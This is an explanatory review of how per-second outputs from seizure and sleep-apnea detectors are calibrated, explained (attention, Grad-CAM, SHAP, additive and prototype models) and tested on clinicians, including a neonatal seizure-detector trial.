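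The paper's performance measures include cross-entropy, but neither the ECE nor a reliability diagram. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it combines calibration with the ability to separate seizures from normal activity. The benefits of model size were also less consistent in Helsinki. The two largest versions seemed to have learned something specific to babies in their first week of life, and Hogan and colleagues suggest training on more varied patients.

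### New hospitals and devices

Calibration on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. With Hogan and colleagues' largest model and a threshold of 0.5, 62 percent of the time marked as seizure was correct in a test group from Cork, where the training data also came from, compared with 85 percent in Helsinki. The Helsinki figure was higher because seizures were much more common there, making up roughly 10 percent of the recordings compared with 1.5 percent in Cork, as calculated from the paper's other figures. The model caught less of the seizure time in Helsinki and wrongly marked a larger share of normal time.

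A difference in how often seizures occur can by itself change what a score means. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on data where seizures are present 10 percent of the time, and is then used in a hospital where they are present 1.5 percent of the time. Even if seizures looked the same in both settings, and so did normal activity, a displayed 0.8 would mean a true probability of about 0.35. A new sensor or a different kind of patient would add errors that are harder to predict.

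Recent work measures calibration, but mostly without this kind of change. *StableSleep* (2025), which stages sleep from a single EEG lead, reports an ECE of about 0.08 on both its validation and test recordings, with middling probabilities slightly too low. *Uncovering Trajectory and Topological Signatures in Multimodal Pediatric Sleep Embeddings* (2026) reports calibration for drops in oxygen and arousals in children, but it uses cross-validation, in which the test patients come from the same pool as the training patients. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* compares several kinds of model on EEG. One model's calibration curve followed the diagonal closely, two models were overconfident at high scores, and two gave middling scores that were too low. The same displayed probability can therefore mean different things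 for different models, even on similar recordings.

Tests on recordings from hospitals new to the models, such as those by Dei Rossi and colleagues and Hogan and colleagues, have mainly measured accuracy and agreement with experts. A hospital that wants to read 0.8 as 80 percent would therefore have to score a sample of its own recordings, draw a reliability diagram and recalibrate if necessary. It would need to repeat the check after a change of sensors, software or patient population.

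## Does the output show why the model flagged an event?

A trace of per-second outputs shows when the model responded, but not what in the recording raised the score. Two models can respond at the same moments to quite different features of the recording. Even if the model is well calibrated, a clinician who sees a score of 0.8 at 02:14:07 learns only how often the model is right about seconds with that score.

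Two hypothetical apnea detectors both receive airflow and chest movement. One responds to flat airflow. The other relies on a side effect of apneas. Sleepers often stir as they start to breathe again, which leaves an artefact, a disturbance in the signal that doesn't come from breathing. This detector has learned that about 20 seconds of apnea usually come before such an artefact, so it marks the 20 seconds before each one. It can do this because these networks also take in signal from after each second. In a seven-hour night with 126 apneas that all end in an artefact, both detectors draw the same 126 bars and report an AHI of 18.

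The next patient breathes normally but kicks or turns in bed 18 times an hour. The airflow detector gives an AHI of 0, while the movement detector gives a result of moderate sleep apnea. A clinician who checked all 126 bars in the first patient would have found an apnea under each one, and no sign that the movement detector also flags movements that occur without apnea.

A model's inputs rule out some reasons for a flag. For example, the ECG-only detector from Almarshad and colleagues cannot have flagged an event because of the airflow signal. For models with more inputs, some developers use weights or gradients from the trained network to colour the recording, which produces a saliency map. Others design the network to display part of its calculation directly.

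### Attention weights

Many recent networks are transformers, which cut the input into pieces and describe each piece with a list of numbers. They then update each list several times using information from the other pieces. For every piece, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each of which is a list of numbers. The attention weight that piece i gives to piece j is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

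where d is the length of the query and key lists. The updated list for piece i is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a program can easily turn them into colours.

Hu and colleagues average their model's attention values and stretch the result along the airflow and oxygen signals. The resulting maps highlight the falls in airflow and oxygen that the AASM rules require. Hu and colleagues take this match as validation that the display lets operators understand the model's reasoning.

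However, a high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large influence. Suppose one piece has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first adds 0.09 to the sum and the second adds 0.5, yet the map would colour the first piece nine times as strongly. Later layers can also cancel or reverse what an earlier layer passed on. Because the weights are never negative, they can't show whether a piece counted for or against an event.

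The match with the AASM rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because flat airflow, the fall in oxygen and the jolt all occur within about a minute of each other. Almost any map that is brightest around apneas will cover these features, whichever of them the model used.

### VOSA and its two errors

The VOSA model, in *Per-Second, Explainable Obstructive Sleep Apnea Detection from Multimodal Time-Series using Vision Transformer*, combines attention maps with per-second labels. A program draws each 30-second epoch as an image 1,920 pixels wide, with 21 signals stacked in rows much as a technologist would see them. The signals include brain activity, eye movements, airflow, breathing effort, snoring, leg movements and oxygen. An image transformer then labels each second. One part of the transformer compares moments in time, and another compares the signals with each other.

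The researchers trained and tested VOSA on recordings from 7,745 patients. Its per-second macro F1 was 82.6 percent. Macro F1 weights the scores for normal, hypopnea and apnea seconds equally, so good results on the many normal seconds can't mask poor results on the other two. For the four severity classes, the macro F1 was 73.5 percent, and VOSA placed 99.2 percent of patients in the right class or a neighbouring one. The paper also reports robust results on a public American dataset. Across the two datasets, F1 was lower for women and for people with a higher body mass index, which a map of a single event can't show.

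Two additions, coloured boxes and an attention map, are meant to make the labels easier to interpret. The boxes show the model's confidence for each second, with red for apnea, orange for hypopnea and grey for normal breathing. In one pair of examples, confidence was lower throughout a hypopnea than throughout an apnea, which is reasonable because hypopneas are harder to recognise. Only the attention map concerns why the model flagged an event. The researchers say the maps show VOSA's "alignment with AASM guidelines".

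It is hard to tell from a map which signal mattered because VOSA receives some signals more than once. Oxygen appears in two rows, drawn at different scales. The American recordings had fewer signals, so the researchers filled the empty rows with copies of signals similar to the missing ones. If a map highlights one copy, the model might have given the same label without it by using the other.

Retraining the network without one of its parts gives firmer evidence, but only about the design as a whole. In a version that processed one epoch at a time, removing the part that compares signals lowered macro F1 from 80.0 to 78.2 percent, while removing the part that compares moments lowered it to 68.8 percent. VOSA therefore depends much more on how the signals change over time than on its separate step for comparing them.

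The researchers also show attention maps for two of VOSA's errors. In one, VOSA placed an apnea and a hypopnea at different times than the human scorer did. The map highlighted a stretch of normal breathing and a change in oxygen, and the researchers suggest that the human label may have been wrong and VOSA's timing more accurate. In the other, VOSA marked a hypopnea where the scorer had marked nothing. The map highlighted a noisy part of the recording, and the researchers suggest that the model may have mistaken the noise for signs of an arousal.

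Both suggestions are plausible, but the maps don't establish either. In each case the map is bright where the model and the scorer disagree, and the researchers decided which was right by looking at the signals, which a clinician could do without the map.

To check the disputed timing, several experts could rescore the stretch without seeing the old label or the model's output. If most agreed with VOSA, the original label would probably be wrong, although VOSA might still have been right for a poor reason. To test the effect of the noise, the researchers could replace the noisy part with clean signal from the same patient and rerun the model. If the model no longer detected a hypopnea, the noise caused the detection. They could then add the same noise to normal breathing in other recordings, first in the brain signals and then in the others, to find out whether the model treats it as an arousal.

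### Gradient maps

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) works on convolutional networks, which run small filters along the signal. Each filter produces a feature map, a series of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded at each moment. If $A_k(t)$ is the response of filter k at time t, T is the number of time steps and y is the network's output, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(t)}, \qquad L(t) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(t)\Big)$$

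The first formula estimates how much the output would rise if filter k responded slightly more strongly. The second adds up the filters' responses at each moment, weighted by those estimates, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map L(t) is meant to show only what raised the output.

Serrano Alarcón, Martínez Madrid and colleagues (2023), in *Obstructive sleep apnea event detection using explainable deep learning models*, applied it to a network that classifies one-minute windows of heart rate, oxygen and breathing effort. They warn that the regions most relevant to the model's decision are not necessarily the apnea itself. In one correctly detected apnea, the bright region covered the fall in oxygen and the accompanying rise in heart rate. In a window correctly classified as normal, nearly the whole minute was bright, so a clinician would have no particular part of it to check.

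They also name the signals that the model used, but Grad-CAM may not be able to identify them. A one-dimensional network like theirs normally mixes its input signals in the first layer, so the map has a single value at each moment for all four signals combined. If the map is bright at second 40, a reader has to look at all four signals at that moment and guess which one caused it.

In children, an AHI of 1 already counts as mild apnea and an AHI of 10 as severe, so missing a few events per hour can change the diagnosis. *An explainable deep-learning architecture for pediatric sleep apnea identification from overnight airflow* (Jiménez-García, García and colleagues, 2023) used 2,612 airflow and oxygen recordings from children with suspected sleep apnea. The network estimates a single count of apneas and hypopneas for each 30-minute segment, and a Grad-CAM map then suggests where in the segment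 they occurred.

The maps were bright at sudden stops in airflow and at falls in oxygen. They were often dark at hypopneas that the human scorers had counted because of an arousal, and in the examples shown the network's count was too low. This makes sense because scorers identify arousals from brain activity, which the network didn't receive. The evidence is only a handful of example segments, but if the pattern holds more widely, a clinician could expect the AHI to be too low in children whose hypopneas mostly end in arousals. The researchers could test this without the maps by checking whether the undercount across all test segments grows with the number of arousal-linked hypopneas.

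One of the Grad-CAM maps from Jiménez-García and colleagues highlights flat stretches of the oxygen signal, where oxygen was normal. They suggest that the network associates these stretches with an absence of events, but add that it might instead be highly sensitive to small changes there. The second interpretation fits the Grad-CAM formula better, because the formula removes whatever lowers the count.

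*An Explainable Deep-Learning Approach to Detect Pediatric Sleep Apnea From Single-Channel Airflow* (Barroso-García, Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues, 2025) compares Grad-CAM with a second method, SHAP, on a network that counts events in 10-minute segments of airflow. SHAP estimates how much the prediction changes, on average, when a given sample of the signal is added to different combinations of the other samples. These contributions can be negative, and they add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that segment and its average prediction. A segment has 2,400 samples, too many to try every combination, so the researchers used an approximation. It assumes that the samples are independent of each other, but neighbouring samples of a breath are not.

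The two methods gave different maps for the same network. Grad-CAM highlighted abrupt changes, especially the start and end of apneas, but missed some weaker events. SHAP picked those up, but also highlighted stretches with no relevant events. The researchers call the methods complementary, which may be right, but when only one map highlights minute 2.1, a clinician can't tell from the maps which is closer to what the network did.

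They also examined two large errors. In one segment, the network predicted 8.02 events where the scorers had found none. The scorers had marked artefacts at two points, and the researchers think the network may have counted these sudden changes in airflow as apneas, much like the invented movement detector. The segment also contained several falls in oxygen without apneas. The network had no oxygen data, but the researchers suggest that a condition such as asthma might have disturbed both oxygen and airflow. The maps didn't show which explanation was right. In the other segment, the network predicted 0.59 events where there were 18. Sixteen of them were hypopneas, and the airflow had fallen too gently for the network to respond.

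### Testing whether a map is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. The simplest test is to change the highlighted part of the signal and run the model again. If the map is right, the score should fall further than when the program changes an equally long part elsewhere. On the first patient's night, the two invented detectors would give results like these:

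| Change to the recording | Airflow detector's score | Movement detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Normal breathing replaces the flat airflow | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Calm signal replaces the jolt | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This shows the difference that was not visible in the traces, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the highlighted part. Many deletion tests use zeros, and in an airflow signal a run of zeros looks like an apnea. The score might then stay high or even rise, and a correct map would fail the test. Normal breathing from the same patient is a better replacement, although a crude join could create an artefact.

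Deletion can also mislead when a program removes many points at once. *TIMING*, a 2025 paper on explaining time-series models, notes that the effects of points that raised the score and points that lowered it can then cancel out. In the paper's tests with measures that avoid this problem, an older gradient method did better than several newer ones.

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned about apnea, so its map should change. If the map still outlines the apnea, it reflects the shape of the signal rather than what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Grad-CAM maps did change, so Grad-CAM passed. Passing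 shows only that the maps depend on the model, and they could still highlight the wrong things.

The most direct test uses a dataset in which only a known pattern, in a known signal at a known time, distinguishes the classes. Researchers train a network on this dataset and check whether the map highlights the pattern. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on artificial data. Common methods generally failed to identify the important signals over time, mainly because they did not separate the importance of a moment from the importance of one signal at that moment. This is a serious weakness for sleep recordings, because a map that colours every signal around 02:14:07 repeats what the bar already showed.

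To evaluate their maps, the paediatric apnea studies compared them with events scored by humans, and Hu and colleagues compared theirs with the AASM rules. These comparisons can show that a map is plausible without showing why the model flagged the event. For example, a map of the movement detector that coloured the flat airflow red would look plausible to a sleep doctor but would be wrong.

### Giving each signal its own score

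Another approach is to build a network whose calculation separates the signals from the start. Vetter, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Neonatal apnea and hypopnea prediction in infants with Robin sequence*, used a neural additive model on overnight recordings of 19 babies whose narrow upper airway puts them at risk of apnea. Each of six signals has its own small network, and the model adds up their results to get a probability, p:

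$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i f_i(x_i) + \beta\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a 30-second window of signal $i$, $f_i$ is that signal's network, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ are constants set in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

Suppose the contributions are +1.8 from nasal pressure, +0.9 from oxygen, +0.3 from breathing effort, +0.1 from the optical pulse signal, −0.2 from heart rate and 0 from carbon dioxide, and β is −1.4. They add up to 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Without the nasal pressure contribution, the total would be −0.3 and the probability 0.43. A nurse could see that this warning depended mostly on nasal pressure and check whether the sensor had slipped.

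The model also produces a map for each signal, and the map's average over the window determines that signal's contribution. The map is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a Grad-CAM map. Its timing is still imprecise, because each point in a breathing map draws on roughly 3 to 10 seconds of signal, depending on filter length, and each point in the oxygen map draws on at least 13 seconds.

This openness did not reduce accuracy much. The model predicted apneas and hypopneas about 15 seconds ahead with an average AUC of 0.80. An ordinary network that could combine the signals freely did not do significantly better, though a comparison on 19 babies could have missed a modest difference.

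The contributions need careful interpretation when signals carry overlapping information. Vetter and colleagues found that a version with only three of the six signals did just as well as the full model, even though the other three had contributed to the full model's output. A signal's contribution therefore applies to this particular model and might be different in another equally accurate one.

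The sum also doesn't show what each small network responds to within its signal. A high contribution from nasal pressure could come from irregular breathing or from an artefact. The researchers removed periods of movement before training and testing, so their results don't show how the model would handle a restless baby. They suggest staff could use the explanations to decide when to distrust a warning, but they did not test this with nurses or doctors.

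### Comparing a recording with stored cases

Clinicians often justify a reading by pointing to a similar case, and a network's output can be supported in a similar way. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for the EEGs of patients in intensive care. Besides seizures, these patients often have repetitive patterns that look somewhat like seizures and may also be harmful. The system sorts samples into six classes: seizures, four such patterns and everything else.

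The researchers used 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, with labels from 124 raters. The network turns each sample into a list of 1,275 numbers and compares it with the lists for a set of prototypes, which are real EEG samples that it selected during training. If $s_p$ is the similarity between the new sample and prototype p, measured by the angle between their lists, and $w_{cp}$ is how strongly that prototype counts towards class c, then the score for the class is

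$$\text{score}_c = \sum_p w_{cp}\, s_p$$

A final step converts the scores into probabilities. Some prototypes belong to two classes because many real EEGs fall between classes. The full display shows the three most influential prototypes beside the new sample and how much each added to the score. It thus presents the new EEG as a probable seizure because it resembles these earlier ones.

The system separated the classes better than an uninterpretable network for the same task. Its average AUC was 0.91 at the original hospital and 0.85 on 1,500 samples from another hospital.

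Barnett and colleagues say their explanations have "perfect fidelity" because the similarities on the screen are the numbers that produce the prediction. This is true of the last step but, as they acknowledge, not of the earlier steps, which determine what counts as similar. A clinician still has to infer whether two samples match in the spacing of their waves, the height of their waves or something else. If the shared feature were electrical noise from the same type of equipment, the display would accurately show a similarity with no medical meaning.

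They also tested the system on readers. Eight people completed the experiment, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. Half had help the first time, so practice alone can't explain the results. With help, the readers saw the EEG, one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's predictions.

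Average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent, and all eight readers improved significantly. They agreed with each other on 62 percent of samples instead of 47 percent, but took about 32 seconds per sample instead of 25. The samples were easier than ordinary ones because the researchers had chosen those on which experts largely agreed.

This is good evidence that the system as a whole helps non-experts, but it doesn't show that the explanation does. The readers saw the predictions and the prototype together, and anyone who copied the model's top choice would also have improved if the model was right more than 47 percent of the time. Copying could also explain the rise in agreement, since people who follow the same model tend to give the same answers. Separating the two effects would require a third condition in which readers saw the predictions without the prototype.

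The system also gives each 50-second sample a single label rather than labelling each second, and the raters labelled only the middle 10 seconds. A program could run the system on overlapping samples from a recording to produce a trace, but each point would then depend on 50 seconds of EEG. The stored cases would help a neurologist judge what kind of activity the patient has, but she would still need the EEG to find where a seizure begins.

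## Do clinicians read recordings better with these outputs in view?

In several studies, clinicians recognised more seizures or scored sleep more accurately when they could see a model's output. Most of these studies can't show that the per-second trace was the reason, because a detector that only reported "this hour contains a seizure" would also help a reader who had missed it. To measure what the trace adds, researchers would have to compare the recording alone, the recording with a plain verdict, and the recording with the same verdict and a trace. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of having a detector, and comparing the last two would measure any further benefit from showing its output over time. The case-based EEG study by Barnett and colleagues has a similar limitation.

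The longest line of evidence concerns a newborn seizure detector developed at University College Cork in Ireland. Its developers compared several displays of its output in 2015, and a randomised trial of the chosen display followed in 2020.

### The neonatal detector

Only about a third of newborns' seizures cause visible signs, and few hospitals always have someone on duty who can read a newborn's full EEG. Many units rely instead on amplitude-integrated EEG (aEEG), which compresses hours of brain activity, usually from two channels, into a band that shows how strong the activity is. A seizure tends to raise its lower edge, but short seizures and those confined to a small area often don't show up.

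*Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm* describes a detector that reads the full EEG:

1. It takes eight channels and cuts each into 8-second windows that overlap by half, so each channel gets a new score every four seconds.
2. It computes 55 features of each window, and a support vector machine turns them into a score between 0 and 1.
3. It smooths each channel's scores over time.
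4. At each moment it keeps only the highest of the eight channel scores, which forms the trace.
5. For a yes/no output, it applies a threshold and then widens every event at both ends, because smoothing delays the score and the edges of a seizure are hard to detect.

The detector keeps the highest score because a newborn's seizure may appear in a single channel. If one channel scores 0.8 and the other seven score 0.1 each, the trace shows 0.8, whereas an average would show 0.19. But one loose electrode can also raise the trace, and the trace doesn't show which channel was responsible.

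### Three displays compared

The developers tested three ways of showing this output over time: a yes/no display, a probability trace and a colour map. The colour map has a row for each channel, so it also shows where in the brain the detector found a seizure. Its colours run from blue for a score of 0 through white to red for 1.

Fourteen people took part, and the paper analyses the answers of the five neonatologists with EEG experience, who best represented the intended users. After two practice examples, they judged nine one-hour recordings. Each recording appeared on four slides, one with the aEEG alone and three with the aEEG plus a different display. The 36 slides came in random order, and readers couldn't go back and change an answer. For each slide, they stated whether there were any seizures, how many, and when each started and ended.

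| What the readers saw | Recordings with seizures that they recognised |
|---|---|
| aEEG alone | 67% |
| aEEG and yes/no output | 80% |
| aEEG and probability trace | 92% |
| aEEG and colour map | 88% |

The readers also correctly identified every recording without seizures, whichever display they had. When they had to give seizure times, they found the largest share of seizure activity with the probability trace, and mistakenly marked the smallest amount of normal activity as seizure with the colour map.

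All three displays used the same detector, so differences between them come from the display or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility. With five readers and fewer than nine recordings containing seizures, the gap between the yes/no output and the probability trace is at most five answers, and the gap between the trace and the colour map is at most two. Readers also saw each recording four times and may have recognised some of them.

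No condition in the experiment gave a single verdict for the whole hour; even the yes/no output was a timeline. The 13-point gain over aEEG alone therefore combines the effect of having a detector with the effect of seeing when it responded. A single verdict might have worked just as well for deciding whether an hour contained a seizure.

The detector also did unusually well on the nine recordings, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.95 to 0.97 in earlier tests. When readers marked the times of seizures, their accuracy fell between that of aEEG alone and that of the detector, so they would have done better by copying the detector. The developers attributed this to the readers' trust in the familiar aEEG. Because the detector made so few mistakes, the test provides little evidence about whether a display helps clinicians find them. The readers also couldn't check the output properly, because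 the slides didn't include the full EEG.

Although readers did best with the probability trace, three of the five found the yes/no output most convenient. Readers can understand it without training, but it doesn't show how far a score was from the threshold.

### The bedside display and its threshold

In the developers' version for the clinical trial, a laptop by the cot shows the probability trace in blue above two aEEG channels. The trace turns red when the score passes 0.5 and a separate check finds no sign of an artefact. Clicking on the trace or the aEEG opens the full EEG from that moment below. Clinicians can therefore check each red stretch against the signals, which they could not do with the slides in the experiment.

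The trial used a cautious threshold of 0.5 because the researchers feared that frequent false alarms would lead staff to distrust the detector or silence it. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, cite earlier tests in which the detector caught 52.6 percent of seizures at that threshold, with 4 false alarms per 100 hours of monitoring. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 75 percent, with 36 false alarms per 100 hours.

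Another hospital might reasonably choose differently. Duckworth, Motan and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Persyst Automated Seizure Detector in the Neonatal Population*, ran Persyst's detector for newborns on 49 one-hour recordings with seizures and 49 without. They judged each hour by its highest score:

| Threshold | Hours with seizures detected | Hours without seizures correctly cleared |
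|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 98% |
| Above 0.8 | 65% | 100% |

The study recommends an alert threshold of 0.4 if an expert will check the EEG after each alert, and 0.6 or higher if staff may start treatment based on the score. Persyst's detector can revise its scores for several minutes as more EEG arrives, so a nurse who looks at the trace twice may see two different scores for the same moment. No clinicians read recordings in the study, so it measures the detector's accuracy but not how useful it is to clinicians reading EEGs.

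### The randomised trial

Pavel and colleagues tested the Cork detector in eight neonatal units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They recruited 264 newborns with suspected seizures or at high risk of them, and analysed 258. All the babies had continuous EEG, and staff could see both the full EEG and the aEEG. For half of the babies, staff also had the detector, which showed the trace. It put a red marker on the aEEG and sounded an alarm whenever the score passed 0.5.

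Every hour, staff recorded on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. Experts who didn't know which babies had the detector later read all the EEGs. A seizure counted only if two experts' markings overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

| Outcome | With detector | Without detector | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
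| Babies without seizures whom staff correctly cleared | 81 of 96 (84.4%) | 82 of 92 (89.1%) | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
| Share of babies identified by staff who had no seizures | 15 of 41 (36.6%) | 10 of 44 (22.7%) | 13.9 (−5.2 to 32.7) |
| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Share of hours marked by staff that had no seizure | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) | 1.9 (−14.0 to 18.6) |

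The detector didn't help staff work out which babies had seizures. All three results for babies were slightly worse with it, though the differences could easily be due to chance. It did help them recognise the hours in which seizures occurred. The gain of 20.8 points was below the researchers' target of 25, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The confidence interval allows for a few babies having contributed many of the hours.

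The results by baby and by hour can differ because a baby counted as recognised if staff recognised a seizure just once. Suppose a baby has seizures in ten separate hours, and staff recognise four of them without the detector and seven with it. The share of hours recognised rises from 40 to 70 percent, but the baby counts as recognised either way. Missing a baby's only seizure, if it is short, affects the share of babies more than the share of hours, because it adds one missed baby but only one missed hour. The six babies whom staff missed despite having the detector all had 40 minutes of seizures or less in total, and for two of them the alarm never sounded.

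The criterion for counting babies was also loose, because a baby counted as recognised if staff marked any hour or gave one treatment dose of antiseizure medicine, even at the wrong time. Three babies with seizures met this criterion although staff had recognised none of their actual seizure hours.

Recognising more seizure hours could matter to patients, because babies with more seizure activity tend to have worse long-term outcomes. But the trial didn't show that the detector reduced seizures. The median total seizure time was 32 minutes per affected baby with the detector and 47 minutes without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 38 minutes less to 16 minutes more.

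The trial by Pavel and colleagues can't rule out a substantial increase in needless treatment with the detector, although they conclude that it is safe and didn't lead to unnecessary medication. They counted a dose as inappropriate if the baby had no confirmed seizure in that hour or the one before. Among babies with seizures, 37.5 percent received at least one such dose with the detector and 31.6 percent without it. Among babies who never had a seizure, 10.4 percent (ten babies) did with the detector and 4.3 percent (four babies) without it. The confidence interval for that last difference runs from 0.3 percentage points fewer to 13.5 more with the detector.

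The benefit seemed larger at weekends, when staff recognised 73 percent of seizure hours with the detector and 37 percent without it. On weekdays the figures were 63 and 47 percent. A shortage of EEG specialists at weekends would explain this, and it fits the researchers' view that less experienced hospitals would benefit more. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and the weekend figures come from only 23 babies.

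Staff knew which babies had the detector, and an alarm may have reminded them to fill in the form as well as helping them notice the seizure. More importantly for the value of a trace, the alarm alone could have produced the whole gain, because staff only had to record the hour of a seizure and could learn that from the sound. The trial is good evidence for a detector that alerts staff in real time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of showing the scores. In early 2024, the review *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* described it as the only multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns.

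### Marking the evidence within a sleep epoch

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* (2022) comes closer to separating the two effects. Technicians reviewed the sleep stages that a neural network had assigned to 30-second epochs of EEG. In one condition, they saw only the predicted stage. In the other, the program also marked where in the epoch the network had found relevant patterns. It drew boxes around the brief bursts and sharp waves typical of N2 sleep, coloured blocks over the slow waves of deep sleep, and a surface that rose and fell with the strength of alpha waves, which fade as a person falls asleep. It also added pink highlights from a saliency map.

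The marks aren't per-second labels, but they show when within the epoch the network responded. Because the predictions were the same in both conditions, any improvement should come from the marks. One technician helped design them and nine others tested them. The scores below are macro F1, multiplied by 100:

| Test | Predicted stage only | Predicted stage and marks | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine technicians, all material | 60.2 | 61.3 | 0.09 |
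| The four with under five years' experience | 56.8 | 60.6 | 0.05 |
| All nine, single epochs shown out of context | 46.6 | 50.3 | 0.03 |

The marks made little difference overall. They may have helped the less experienced technicians, and may help when a reader can't see the epochs before and after, but this is weak evidence from a few people. The paper's discussion gives different p-values for the first two rows, 0.17 and 0.02.

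On another set of recordings, technicians scored 43.2 without AI and 68.0 with both predictions and marks. The two sets of recordings differ, so the gains can't simply be subtracted. Still, the whole system added about 25 points and the marks added 1, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the predictions.

The marks also did not help technicians catch the network's errors, which occurred in 121 of the 392 test epochs. The less experienced group noticed 27 percent of the wrong predictions without the marks and 31 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that the program showed only patterns relevant to the stage it had predicted. If it wrongly chose N2, the technician saw its evidence for N2 and nothing that pointed to another stage.

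Seven of the nine said the system helped them review predictions. One technician noticed that the network sometimes misclassified slow drift caused by sweat as the waves of deep sleep, and from then on checked the marked stretches whenever the network predicted deep sleep. A stage label alone would not have shown which waves the network had counted. Two experienced technicians didn't find the system useful. One thought it marked too much, and the other worked too fast to look at it.

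### Directing readers to uncertain stretches

A display can also save time by showing readers which parts need their attention. Holm, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*, left gaps in the hypnogram wherever their model was unsure of the sleep stage. Three technologists each scored ten nights. On some they reviewed every epoch of a standard program's scoring, and on the others they reviewed only the gaps. Agreement is with ten experts who had scored the same nights earlier:

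| Technologist | Minutes per night, full review | Minutes per night, gaps only | Kappa, full review | Kappa, gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, experienced | 30 | 21 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2, experienced | 37 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 3, less experienced | 111 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

All three readers worked faster, and only one agreed noticeably less with the experts. That is promising, but the two conditions used different scoring programs, and readers who skip most of the night will finish sooner regardless of the display. A fairer test of the gaps would use one program throughout and ask technologists to review the whole night with the gaps visible or hidden.

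The quality of the suggestions matters at least as much as how a program displays them. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), 16 sleep technologists scored an hour of sleep with and without suggested stages. All the suggestions came from human scoring, though the screen labelled half of them as coming from AI, and the researchers made some wrong on purpose. On a standard PSG, accuracy was 85.4 percent without suggestions, 90.8 percent with correct ones and 82.1 percent with wrong ones. About a third of the suggestions were wrong, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. On a simpler recording that patients can set up at home, about 42 percent were wrong and accuracy fell from 81.5 to 78.3 percent.

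The paper's estimate that suggestions could save 17 minutes on a two-hour scoring job comes from comparing correct suggestions with wrong ones. The technologists were slightly slower with suggestions than without them, at 2.0 seconds per epoch instead of 1.9. The experiment tests the effect of a verdict on each epoch, so it doesn't measure what a timeline adds.

### Listening to the EEG

Members of the Cork group have also turned the detector's output into sound. In the 2015 experiment, a program raised the EEG to an audible pitch and played an hour of it in six minutes, increasing the volume where the detector indicated a possible seizure. The listeners, including some from outside healthcare, rarely mistook normal activity for a seizure but missed many seizures.

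Gomez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG*, used a newer detector to control the playback speed. The detector gives each channel a seizure score every second, and the highest score sets the speed. One second of audio covers a minute of EEG at the maximum score and an hour at the minimum. On average, an hour of EEG took about five seconds to hear.

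Twenty-three clinicians heard five examples and then judged 79 recordings by ear alone. By majority vote, they identified 42 of the 47 babies with seizures (89 percent) and correctly ruled out seizures in 25 of the 32 without (78 percent). Gomez-Quintana and colleagues report that the majority vote was as accurate as experts reading the full EEG and more accurate than the detector alone.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant, but with 79 recordings, even a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. A majority vote is also usually more accurate than the individual voters. If 23 listeners were each right only 60 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 84 percent of the time, close to the actual figure of 85 percent. Real listeners tend to struggle with the same recordings,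 so these clinicians were probably each right more than 60 percent of the time, but one nurse listening alone would probably do worse than the vote.

The detector's scores in the comparison were averaged over 60 seconds, while Gomez-Quintana and colleagues used a 15-second filter for the sound to preserve more short seizures. Some of the listeners' advantage may therefore come from the lighter smoothing.

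The sound also makes listeners miss seizures that the detector misses. If the detector scores a two-minute seizure close to 0, the seizure plays in about a thirtieth of a second, too fast for anyone to recognise. In the five babies whose seizures the listeners missed, the detector's average score was 0.23, compared with 0.79 in the babies whose seizures they caught.

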